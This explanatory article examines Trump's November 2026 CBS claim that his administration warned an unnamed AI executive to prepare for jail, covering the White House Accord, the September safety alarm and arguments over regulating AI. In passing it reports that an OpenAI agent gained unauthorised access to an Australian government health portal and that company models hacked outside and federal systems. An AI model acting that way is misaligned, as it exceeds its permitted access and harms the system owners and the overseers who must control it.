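# Trump's claim that his administration threatened to jail an AI executive (November 2026)

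## US policy on AI companies before the interview

In an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November 2026, President Donald Trump said his administration had once told the leader of a big artificial intelligence (AI) company to get ready for jail. Trump said the executive then changed course.

Trump gave no name, company, date or offence, and the claim rests on his word. It is also hard to judge without knowing what rules AI companies were working under that autumn, and there were very few. The United States had no federal statute on the safety of advanced AI models, and Congress was at an impasse over whether to pass one, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies instead had a one-page voluntary agreement with the president, which was less than six weeks old on the day of the broadcast.

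### The companies and the Justice Department

Six American companies matter most in the White House's dealings with the AI industry. Five build AI models: OpenAI (chief executive Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. The sixth, Nvidia, whose chief executive is Jensen Huang, designs the chips that much of the industry uses.

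The Justice Department (DOJ) investigates and prosecutes federal crimes. The president appoints its head, the attorney general, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them. The FBI, which is part of the department, does much of the investigating. Prosecutors can ask a court to jail someone, but they cannot keep anyone in jail without a judge's approval. The DOJ has no general authority over how companies build or test AI models, so it needs a crime to investigate before it can act against an executive.

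Until the autumn, the administration's main policy tool for advanced AI was an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies. Trump signed it on 2 June (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409--Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Much of it concerns computer security. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that agencies must strengthen government systems against attackers who use AI and work with private companies to do the same for other systems.

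For AI companies, the important part of the order was early government access to their models. An earlier draft had asked them to let the government see advanced models 90 days before release. The version Trump signed asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). This was the only review in place. Companies take part voluntarily, and the administration kept its terms confidential. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the terms (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

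### The September alarm

A resignation at Anthropic set off a national argument about AI safety in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left with a warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied publicly that employees "earnestly" believed AI could kill all of humanity within the next decade, and put the risk at more than 10%. *Trump Says He Told an AI Executive to Kiss His Family Goodbye* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the exchange caused outrage and some panic online.

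The 10% figure is one well-placed person's judgement, since there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. It also concerns systems that do not exist yet, and according to the same newsletter, Hubinger considered current models low-risk. Though outside critics of the industry had offered similar estimates for years, this one became news largely because Hubinger was still a senior employee of a company building the technology.

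Amodei then wrote an essay urging the industry to slow down, and by mid-month Altman also agreed that it had to, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

AI systems had also already broken into outside computer systems, which was harder to dismiss as speculation than Hubinger's estimate. In late September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics in June (The Daily Beast, *Angry Trump Cuts Off Female Reporter to Go On Crackpot Rant*, 2026). On 29 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That same week, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus was found to contain a warning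 to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

Trump dismissed the alarm and the calls for a slowdown as a hoax. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the only "guardrails" AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In this debate, guardrails are legal or voluntary limits on how companies develop or use AI. Though boastful, the post implies that safety depends on the president's judgement in stepping in when something goes wrong, and that companies do not need binding rules in advance. As Trump describes it, the jail warning was an intervention of this kind.

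### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after that post, Trump hosted nearly 20 technology leaders for lunch at the White House, including Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Amodei. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also attended; Altman was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Afterwards Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on Truth Social. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

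The one-page document sets out "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies commit to internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to giving their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. The second commitment was plainly a response to the summer's incidents. Outside evaluators are to assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review internal reports on how well the controls work.

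All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but neither description gives it legal force. Duball points out that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. A company that signed the Accord and then did nothing would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

Trump also talked about enforcement that day, though he was discussing misuse of AI and not the Accord. He told reporters that frontier models, the most capable ones, would serve good ends, and that when they did not, "I believe we are going to nab them." He named the DOJ, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do it. The list is slightly odd because the CIA is a foreign intelligence service with no police powers at home, and because it omits the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers and can do so without proving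 a crime. But the remark shows that Trump had the main elements of his CBS story more than five weeks before he told it: companies would police themselves, and federal agents would catch whoever did wrong.

The participants disagreed about what the Accord meant. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the Accord a start. The text gives some support to their view, since it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". The Speaker of the House, the Republican Mike Johnson, was discouraging about the prospects for such laws. He told reporters that technology had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete and that consensus was elusive.

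For two months the Accord had no official timetable. Then, on 3 December, the chairs of the administration's AI task force met the companies and settled the first deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls a "nonbinding" accord. The six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under the terms that the White House announced and that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the first board reviews also have a January date, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. (These later accounts list SpaceX where the September ones list xAI. It is the same signatory.)

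These dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but they do not make it enforceable. They also came almost a month after Trump's CBS interview. At the time of the interview the Accord had no deadlines, so no company could have missed one.

### A new name for AI

On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed an executive order that explains the Accord's title. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) makes Super Intelligence (SI) the federal government's official name for artificial intelligence and requires executive departments and agencies to use it in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

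In the industry, "superintelligence", written as one word, usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Trump's order uses "Super Intelligence" for anything the United States Code already calls artificial intelligence, according to the definition quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The Code's definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, which would include a film recommendation service. An "Accord on Super Intelligence" is therefore an agreement about AI in general, including the AI that companies sell today.

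The new name has not so far changed anyone's legal position. The order does not apply to statutes, and existing legal definitions stand for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. Trump asked Congress to write the name into law and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, has promised that Congress will not go along. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", but as late as 6 December, Giella found both names in use on the websites of the State and Energy departments.

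On 29 September, a reporter outside the West Wing asked Trump what regulations were coming and who should be accountable if an AI agent committed a crime. Trump interrupted, "It's not AI, it's S.I.," and went on to talk about the name, according to The Daily Beast. The reporter was in effect asking when someone at an AI company might have to answer for what its systems do. That question bears on Trump's later claim that his administration threatened to jail an AI executive, though the threat may not have been made by then.

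### The midterms and the interview

Republicans lost the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. By 6 November, with some races still open, Democrats had gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives and seven in the Senate, and CBS News projected that they would control both chambers. Once the new Congress takes office in January 2027, any federal law on AI will need Democratic votes. It will also need Trump's signature, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto.

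Voters also acted on AI more directly. In dozens of local votes across the country, they backed restrictions on new data centres, the large buildings of computers where companies train and run AI models. They also elected candidates, mostly Democrats, who had promised tighter control of the industry's expansion. Yildirim suggests that these results might push the administration to take AI safety more seriously. Perhaps they will, but a town can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills, water supply or noise, without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. Local limits on building also don't restrict what companies may do with their models. The votes are good evidence that the industry had become unpopular, but they reveal little about which rules voters wanted for it.

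The election also explains the timing of the interview. Trump recorded it at the White House on Friday 6 November, three days after the vote, for the CBS news programme *60 Minutes*, and CBS promoted it as his first sit-down interview since the Democratic victories. The interviewer was Ross Douthat, who made his name as a conservative columnist at The New York Times and had only recently become a CBS News correspondent. According to *Trump Grilled on Midterm Losses, His Own Mortality in ‘60 Minutes’ Interview* (Katz, 2026), Douthat repeatedly pushed back on Trump's answers, pressing him on his part in the Republican defeat and on his growing personal wealth.

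On the Sunday of the broadcast, Nvidia's Huang admitted to an affair with an executive whom the United States accuses of spying for China. China denies the accusation. Trump told reporters that evening that he had not spoken to Huang about the affair and hoped Huang would stay on as chief executive.

The network's advance notice of the interview, CBS News' *Sunday* (2026), lists the Republican losses, congressional investigations, the wars in Iran and Ukraine, and the economy as Douthat's subjects, but not AI.

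## What Trump said, and whether it can be confirmed

The network did not mention AI in its advance notice, but Douthat asked about AI's risks in the interview. Trump replied that people had exaggerated them and that the DOJ could manage them, and he told the story of the jail warning to show how.

### The exchange

*Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "Somebody was reported to us to be doing something bad with AI," and "We called them very strongly and said, get ready to go to jail." Trump said the caller also told the executive to give his wife a kiss goodnight.

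Douthat asked who the person was. Trump said he could not say, then repeated the warning. This sequence comes from *特朗普自曝警告某AI巨头CEO：准备坐牢*, a Chinese-language post by 穗城流年 (2026) on the news portal Sina. In the second telling, the caller asks, "Do you like the color orange?", a reference to the orange uniforms that many American jails issue. The caller tells the executive to go home, see his wife and children and kiss them goodnight, because "tomorrow morning you are going to jail".

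Trump said the executive "totally changed everything" after the call. When Douthat asked whether the person was a leader at a major AI company, Trump answered, "One of the big ones." He also said he doubted that the person had acted maliciously but allowed that it was possible, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* (2026).

The first telling mentions a wife and the prospect of jail, and the second adds the children, the uniform and the deadline of the next morning. People add detail when they repeat a story for effect, so it would be unwise to treat the second version as a record of what the caller said. Readers of the English coverage can easily miss the difference. Yildirim, for example, presents the tip and the orange question as one continuous answer.

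Accounts also disagree about who first said that the person "totally changed everything". Yildirim attributes the words to Trump, and EconoTimes also says Trump described the change. In the version by 穗城流年, Douthat begins to guess at the person's identity, then says that the person changed everything, and Trump gives a reply that translates from the Chinese as "absolutely right, yes, sir".

The Chinese speaker labels are probably wrong. People in Trump's anecdotes quite often call him "sir", and he is unlikely to have called Douthat that. The lines make better sense if Trump cut into Douthat's guess to say that the person had changed everything, and then acted out the executive's meek reply. This is an inference from a translation, and the CBS video is the authority on who spoke. If Douthat was the first to say that the person had changed everything, Trump still endorsed the description,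 but his claim is a little weaker because the words were someone else's.

Quotations from the interview need care because CBS published it in two forms. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) covers the broadcast, and CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump* (2026) covers the longer conversation. In *‘60 Minutes’ Edited Trump the Way He Sued Them for Editing Harris*, Molloy (2026) compared the broadcast with the 51-minute extended video and found that CBS had cut more than 28 minutes. In places, the editors removed the middle of an answer and joined the ends. On Ukraine, for example, the broadcast goes from a sentence about the hatred between Zelenskyy and Putin straight to Trump's claim that the war would never have started under him, omitting the remark about a "rigged" election in between.

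CBS's text of an earlier interview with Trump, in April 2026, was also heavily edited, sometimes in mid-sentence, and rearranged, according to a note in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). The extended version is therefore the better source for what Trump said about the jail warning, and in what order.

As far as anyone has reported, Trump has not disowned the passage by blaming the editing, though he is quick to complain about how his interviews and others are edited. He sued CBS over its editing of a 2024 interview with Kamala Harris, and in January 2026 his press secretary passed on a threat to sue the network again if it did not air an interview in full. Molloy, writing three days after the November broadcast, knew of no White House comment on the cuts.

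### What Trump left out

| | What Trump said | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| The tip | Someone reported the person "to us" | Who made the report, and whether it went to the White House or the DOJ |
| The call | "We" made it | The caller's name and office |
| The recipient | A leader at "one of the big ones" | Name, company and position |
| The conduct | "Something bad with AI" | What the person did, and whether it harmed anyone |
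| The date | Nothing | Even the year |
| The law | The penalty was jail | The offence |
| The investigation | Nothing | Whether the DOJ opened one |
| The result | The person changed "everything" | What changed, and what became of the case |

Trump gave no name, specific allegation or evidence, according to the subheading of IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* (2026).

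The identity of the caller is one of the more important gaps. In the headlines of the articles by Yildirim and Wilkins, Trump himself makes the threat, but he said "we" throughout. A call from a federal prosecutor could be a step in a criminal case, which would make it very different from a call from a political adviser or the president.

The conduct is just as unclear. Wilkins describes the story as being about vague AI safety problems, which is more than Trump said. Doing "something bad with AI" could equally mean releasing a dangerous model or using a chatbot to commit ordinary fraud. If it was fraud, the story would have very little to do with the risks Douthat had asked about, because catching a fraudster who runs an AI company does not make AI models safer.

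The caller's threat of jail by the next morning also seems at odds with Trump's doubt that the executive meant any harm. An arrest that fast would require prosecutors to have most of their evidence of a crime already. If they had it, it is odd that they dropped the matter when the executive's behaviour changed, since that would not undo the crime. If they did not, the caller was bluffing. Or perhaps the executive had only planned to do the bad thing, and the call came in time to prevent it. Trump's words are consistent with all of these explanations, and with a milder conversation that was exaggerated in the retelling.

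### Responses after the broadcast

On 9 November, the day after the broadcast, EconoTimes described both the warning and the claimed change in behaviour as unverified. Three days later, *Quand Trump souhaitait envoyer le patron d’un géant de l’IA en prison* (2026), from the French site Off Investigation, still treated the story as a claim by Trump. Neither Yildirim nor EconoTimes reports a confirmation from the White House, the DOJ or any AI company.

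We can infer little from the silence, because most of the people who could settle the matter would keep quiet whether or not it happened. The DOJ does not normally discuss people it investigated but never charged. A company that confirmed the story would reveal that one of its leaders had come within a night of jail, while a denial would contradict a president whose goodwill the company wants and lead reporters to ask the next company on the list.

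The DOJ had an obvious chance to mention such a success on 5 November, the day before Trump recorded the interview. It announced a Super Intelligence Task Force that day to deal with unlawful uses of AI, including fraud by individuals and companies. According to EconoTimes, the announcement did not link the task force to anything like the jail warning. This is only weak evidence against the story, because the DOJ would still have reason not to boast about warning an executive it had not charged. The announcement may also explain why Trump thought of the DOJ so readily the next day.

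On the same day, the DOJ made public an indictment of three foreign nationals. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors accuse them of using AI to pose as company bosses and lawyers, and say businesses lost over $129 million from 2024 to 2026. A court may reject these allegations, but defence lawyers and reporters can test them because they specify the number of defendants, the method, the losses and the period. Trump's story includes none of these details, and the DOJ did not connect the indictment to it.

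### The post of 14 September

Trump had made a similar claim before, and that time he named someone. In his Truth Social post of 14 September, he called a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needed. He also claimed that his administration had kept people in AI from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", and gave "Dario (Anthropic!)" as an example. He added that Amodei was now "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Yildirim connects the post with the interview but says it is unclear whether they concern the same incident.

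There is some reason to think the two statements describe the same incident. In each, the administration steps in to stop a leading figure in the AI industry from doing something "bad", and the person behaves differently afterwards. The statements were also made only eight weeks apart. The post counts against the theory that Trump made the story up on the spot when Douthat pressed him, because it shows he had been claiming since at least mid-September that his administration restrained AI executives. It does not confirm the claim, however, since it also comes from Trump.

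But the differences seem more important. In the post, Trump does not mention a call, the DOJ or jail, and he refers to "people" in the plural. He accuses Amodei of only pretending to have reformed, whereas he told Douthat that the executive had "totally changed everything". He also told Douthat that he could not name the person, which is hard to understand if it was Amodei, since Trump had already named him to millions of readers.

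When Trump wrote in September of stopping Amodei, he may have been referring to his publicly documented conflict with Anthropic, which began in February 2026 when the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened the company on Truth Social with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the changeover. He may also have meant nothing specific by the September post, which describes no particular act by Amodei, let alone a crime. It would be wrong to read the CBS interview as supplying one.

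### The guesses about identity

Trump mentioned a wife and children, so people have looked at executives' families to work out whom he meant. Yildirim reasons that this seems to rule out OpenAI's Altman, who is married to a man, and Anthropic's Amodei, who by Yildirim's account has no children. Wilkins considers more executives, noting that Apple's Tim Cook has no children of his own, Altman has a husband and a son, and Musk is divorced. Wilkins writes that Amodei "may or may not" have children, while Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang have wives and children. Wilkins says going further would be "pure guesswork".

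Inferring from the quote that the executive has a wife and children is guesswork. The children appear only in Trump's second, more colourful telling. "Kiss your wife and children goodnight" is also the sort of thing people in films say to a man about to lose his freedom, and someone improvising the line would not first check whether the man had a family. If Trump was reconstructing the call from memory or embellishing it, the mention of a wife and children is not evidence about the executive.

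Even if the detail is accurate, it does not narrow the field by much, because having a wife and children is common among men of that age and position. Google's Pichai also has a wife and children. Trump did not say that the person was a chief executive, either. Douthat asked about a leader at a major AI company, who might be a president, a chief scientist or the head of a division. Each of the big companies has several such people, and most of them are unknown to the public. It is also unclear which companies count as "the big ones", since Microsoft and Amazon are large but did not sign the Accord.

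Readers have also tried political clues. Wilkins quotes a Reddit user who was certain that the executive was Amodei because everyone else had "bent the knee" to Trump. Another user asked in reply whether Amodei had children at all. The first user assumed that Trump threatens only people who oppose him. But the executive in the story gave in completely, so he is presumably on good terms with the president by now. That would make Amodei, whom Trump was still mocking in September, one of the less likely candidates.

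The guesses about Huang are based in good part on timing, because he admitted the affair on the day of the broadcast. According to Yildirim, the spying allegation is that China recruited the woman to gather information about Nvidia's most advanced hardware, and perhaps to persuade Huang to lobby for looser limits on chip sales. That allegation is about her and does not describe Huang doing "something bad with AI".

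Trump's remarks about Huang that evening also fit badly with the jail warning. He called Huang "a fine person", though he added that "you never know what is going on", and he was still open to taking Huang to the Philippines and China later that month. There is no evidence that he was speaking about a man whom his own officials had once told to prepare for jail, though perhaps a president could speak so warmly of such a man. Huang disputes that the woman was a Chinese asset. After he testified to the Senate on 3 December, Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that a Justice Department official had said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Lawmakers signalled that their own investigation would continue.

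No public evidence connects any named executive with the jail warning.

### Earlier stories of private warnings

Trump often tells stories in which he privately threatens someone and the person promptly gives in. A few of these stories involve people who were free to dispute his account.

In January 2026, Trump said that President Emmanuel Macron of France had agreed to raise French drug prices after Trump threatened tariffs on French goods. Macron's office replied publicly that the French president does not set medicine prices, that the social security system regulates them, and that they had remained stable. Unusually, this claim can be checked without relying on anyone's memory of a conversation. If French prices did not rise, the result Trump claimed did not happen, whatever he may have said to Macron.

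Trump also said that during the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, he told both governments to stop or lose their trade with the United States, and that they stopped. India's foreign ministry said trade had not come up in its conversations with American officials. Pakistan thanked Trump for his part in the ceasefire and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. The two governments disagree about how much Trump mattered, and each has its own reasons for its version. In November, Trump was still telling Douthat that he had "settled eight wars". Molloy found that passage in the extended interview but not in the broadcast.

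One story has better support. At a rally in February 2024, Trump said he had once told the leader of a large NATO country that he would not defend it against Russia if it failed to pay its share. He did not name the leader. A month earlier, Thierry Breton, then a member of the European Commission, had said he heard Trump tell the Commission's president in 2020 that the United States would never come to Europe's aid if it were under attack. Breton thus confirmed that Trump issued private warnings of this kind, but not the particular conversation in Trump's anecdote, which had a different setting and involved a different person.

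The best-documented example is Trump's phone call on 2 January 2021 to Brad Raffensperger, the Republican official in charge of elections in Georgia. Trump pressed him to find enough votes to reverse Trump's defeat in the state. The next day Trump complained on Twitter that Raffensperger had been unable or unwilling to answer his questions. The Washington Post then published a recording of the call. In the most striking part, which Trump had left out of his account, he told Raffensperger that failing to act on supposed ballot fraud was "a criminal offense" and "a big risk to you". Raffensperger did not change the result.

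These cases can't show how often Trump tells the truth, because they are only the ones somebody could check, and most of his private conversations can't be checked. Still, the evidence has generally supported the threats in these stories more than the surrenders. Breton's account and the Georgia recording show that Trump does deliver harsh private warnings, in one case about criminal liability. But the French government contradicted his account of an instant surrender, India disputed another, and no surrender followed in Georgia. If the pattern holds here, it is easier to believe that someone in the administration made an angry call to an AI executive than that the executive "totally changed everything" because of it.

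### The records a real warning would leave

The Georgia call could be checked because someone recorded it. If the jail warning took place, it should also have left some evidence, though that evidence may be less conclusive.

The FBI normally logs tips about suspected crimes, whether they come from a member of the public or a company employee. If agents then open an investigation, they create a file with a number, a date and a stated reason. Prosecutors may also send a target letter, which notifies a person that they are likely to face charges. Trump did not mention a letter, but prosecutors do not have to send one.

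A call from the White House should appear in telephone logs or the caller's diary, but if an official used a personal phone and wrote nothing down, the only record might be an entry on a phone bill. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 requires the White House to preserve records of official business, but the public cannot request them until five years after a president leaves office, and a president can keep some categories closed for up to twelve. The public can already request Justice Department files under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department can withhold law-enforcement records and would have a strong privacy argument for protecting someone it never charged.

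There should be more evidence on the company's side. An executive threatened in the evening with jail the next morning will call a lawyer within minutes, and the lawyer will try to reach whoever made the threat. The company's lawyers and board would probably hear of it soon afterwards. Legal privilege protects much of what these people say to each other, but not the fact that a lawyer called the DOJ that night. US securities rules probably would not require a listed company, such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta or Nvidia, to disclose a threat against one executive that went away within a day. The rules apply to important legal proceedings that a company knows the government is planning against it.

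The change of conduct would be the hardest part of Trump's account to hide, because the leader of a large AI company cannot change "everything" alone. Engineers would have to withdraw or rewrite a product, managers would have to explain why, and there would be emails about it. Dozens of people might know that the company had abruptly reversed itself, even if few of them knew the reason. But without a date or a description of the conduct, an outsider cannot identify the change, since AI companies alter their products and policies all the time and almost any of those changes could fit Trump's account.

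Congress is better placed than journalists to find out. Democrats will chair the committees of both chambers from January 2027, which will give them the power to issue subpoenas. A committee could ask the attorney general for the date of the call and the name of the official who made it. It could also ask the leaders of each large AI company, under oath, whether anyone in the administration ever told them to get ready for jail.

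## Whether prosecutors can stand in for AI safety rules

Trump told Douthat that the DOJ can manage AI's risks. If it can, the country does not need strict rules for the companies that build AI. We can judge that argument even if nobody confirms the call, because it is about what the government should do the next time something goes wrong.

Few people have published a reaction to the warning itself. Wilkins writes that it "remains to be seen" whether Trump is telling the truth. Yildirim observes, a little drily, that Trump wants people to trust him with AI labs because he claims to have threatened someone who runs one, but quotes no outside critic. Reuters (2026) left the warning out of *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, which reports only his comments on risk, safeguards and China. So most of the critics in this debate wrote about AI rules in general, many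 of them before the broadcast.

### Trump's case for acting case by case

Douthat asked Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. Trump replied that the risk was manageable and "not nearly as real as they talked." He said "I don't mind guardrails," but he did not want rules that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He also said he would work with Democrats on the subject. Reuters reads this as a partial shift by a president who had preferred to let technology companies police themselves, though it is unclear how far he would go.

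In a late September interview, Trump had said more about the harm regulation could do (transcript in TIME, 2026). He warned that if companies seek regulation, "they", apparently the regulators, "can put you out of business". He said companies had to be responsible for themselves. He also said the United States was "winning against the world by a lot", with trillions of dollars of investment coming in, and that he wanted to keep winning.

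The same interviewers asked Trump about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal government websites. He said the companies were not allowed to do that and could face "penalties that are not going to be acceptable to them", according to Stan (2026) in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Trump added that he did not have to destroy the industry.

The best argument for acting case by case is speed. Congress takes years to pass a law, and AI may have changed by the time the law takes effect. An official can make a phone call right away and deal with the facts of the case. Even Amodei, who wants legislation, accepts that lawmakers are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

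Trump is also right that the government already has ways to restrain AI companies. In his post of 14 September he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. So an administration can hold up an advanced model without a new AI law. However, the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was over limits on military use, and officials can use the same power against a company that annoys them, even if its model isn't dangerous.

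Trump's claim that the risk is small has much less support. When a reporter asked him on 29 September what a bad actor could do with the technology, Trump began by saying that "a good actor" could make medical discoveries (Roll Call transcript, *Press Gaggle*, 2026). The medical benefits may be enormous, but they don't reduce the risks. Amodei is alarmed by those risks even though he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

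### How much a lead over China allows

The argument about China is the one that most often persuades people who take the risks seriously. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, a rival government may end up controlling the most powerful AI systems, and the world will be no safer from AI accidents.

Trump's claim that China had no restrictions of the kind that people want for American companies is wrong as stated. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many generative AI services to the public. But the government wrote those rules largely to control what chatbots say about politics, and they do not limit how fast developers may improve their models. Beijing does not seem keen on such a limit either. Scribner reports that when American executives called for a slowdown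 in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed "fear-mongering". Trump is therefore probably right on the point that matters most to him, which is that China would not slow down just because the United States did.

Whether the United States can adopt an AI safety rule and keep its lead over China depends on the size of the lead and the kind of rule. Trump says China is about a year behind. If a law held every new model back for a month of testing, American companies' lead would shrink to about eleven months. It wouldn't shrink further with each new model, as long as the companies kept working on the next one during testing.

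A limit on the speed of progress is different, because the delay it causes grows every year. Suppose American companies slowed to three-quarters of their present speed, while Chinese companies improved their models as fast as the Americans do now. China would gain three months every year and close a one-year gap in four years. These speeds are invented, and Chinese companies might slow down too if they had fewer new American models to learn from. Still, the example shows that Trump's argument is much stronger against a general slowdown than against audits or tests before release. He has not explained why keeping up with China means that models should not be tested before release.

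### What case-by-case enforcement requires of a president

Trump's approach also needs a president who can tell which companies are behaving badly. His opinions of the executives have been changeable. In mid-September he mocked Amodei for pretending to be an angel. On 27 September he had Amodei and his wife to dinner for more than two hours, and the next day he told TIME that Amodei was a "very smart guy" and "maybe different than I thought". (The two men's bad terms had been one reason to doubt that Amodei was the executive in Trump's story. The dinner weakens that reason, but it is not evidence that he was the executive.) When the interviewers asked whether he trusted Altman, Trump said that he liked Altman and that Altman was smart but, as Stan notes, did not say whether he trusted him.

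An executive's manner over a meal is a poor guide to whether a company's models are safe, though Trump may well have understood Amodei better after their dinner. Officials would need test results to judge safety, and under a voluntary system the companies decide how much to hand over.

Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies but told TIME that the government might take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, as it had in the chipmaker Intel. He said the Intel stake had made about $60 billion. OpenAI had reportedly offered Washington 5% of the company in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake. If the government owned part of an AI company, it would lose money whenever a prosecution reduced the company's value. It could still prosecute, but it would have a financial reason not to, even though prosecutors would be the public's only protection against a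 dangerous model.

### The case for standing law

Standing law means published rules that apply to every company before anything has gone wrong. Its most prominent supporter in the industry is Amodei, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns of losing control over AI systems, of their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and of serious economic disruption. He argues that commercial competition makes all these dangers worse and that AI has advanced extremely fast since about the summer. He therefore wants companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax," says a "high IQ" president*, he wants an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits, and guardrails that governments coordinate internationally.

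David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI "czar", replied that Altman and Amodei run the companies, so they can control the pace themselves without a regulatory framework. This is quite an effective reply to two executives who say they want to slow down, but it is less effective as a policy because a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the companies that don't. If the companies agree to hold back their products, they risk breaking antitrust law, which is meant to stop such agreements between competitors. Legislation can solve both problems, at least within the United States, by putting the same limit on every company.

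Amodei returned to the subject in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of an AI disaster isn't fixed. It depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing "(or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Legal requirements are for unwilling developers, such as one that sees a warning sign three days before a launch and would rather not look into it.

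To warn that developer privately, officials would first need a tip. Trump's officials acted because "somebody was reported to us". The people most likely to notice trouble are the company's own employees, who may lose their jobs for speaking up, so tips depend on laws that protect them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It also requires the developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Even Trump's preferred method therefore works better with some standing law behind it.

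Other AI companies also learn nothing from a private call. If an executive really did change everything, competitors still don't know what the "something bad" was and could be doing it now. With a published rule, all of them would have known what to avoid, and the rule would remain in force after the officials who made the call left office.

Prosecution can also come too late. Catching a fraudster after the first few victims still helps, and courts can often order the money returned, but some AI harms can't be undone. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can copy them, and they can't be recalled. If the model can help someone build a biological weapon, the government needs to know that before the weights are published.

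Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, wants regulation but doesn't trust Amodei to write it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that regulation shapes incentives by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others, and that the present race between "unencumbered" companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic is winning this race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. Its lead gives it an obvious reason to like rules that slow everyone down.

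This is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but a weaker one to think Amodei insincere, and Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the proposal, though a freeze would leave their companies behind Anthropic. They may have had their own motives, but protecting Anthropic's lead was surely not one of them.

### Three proposals in Congress

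By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

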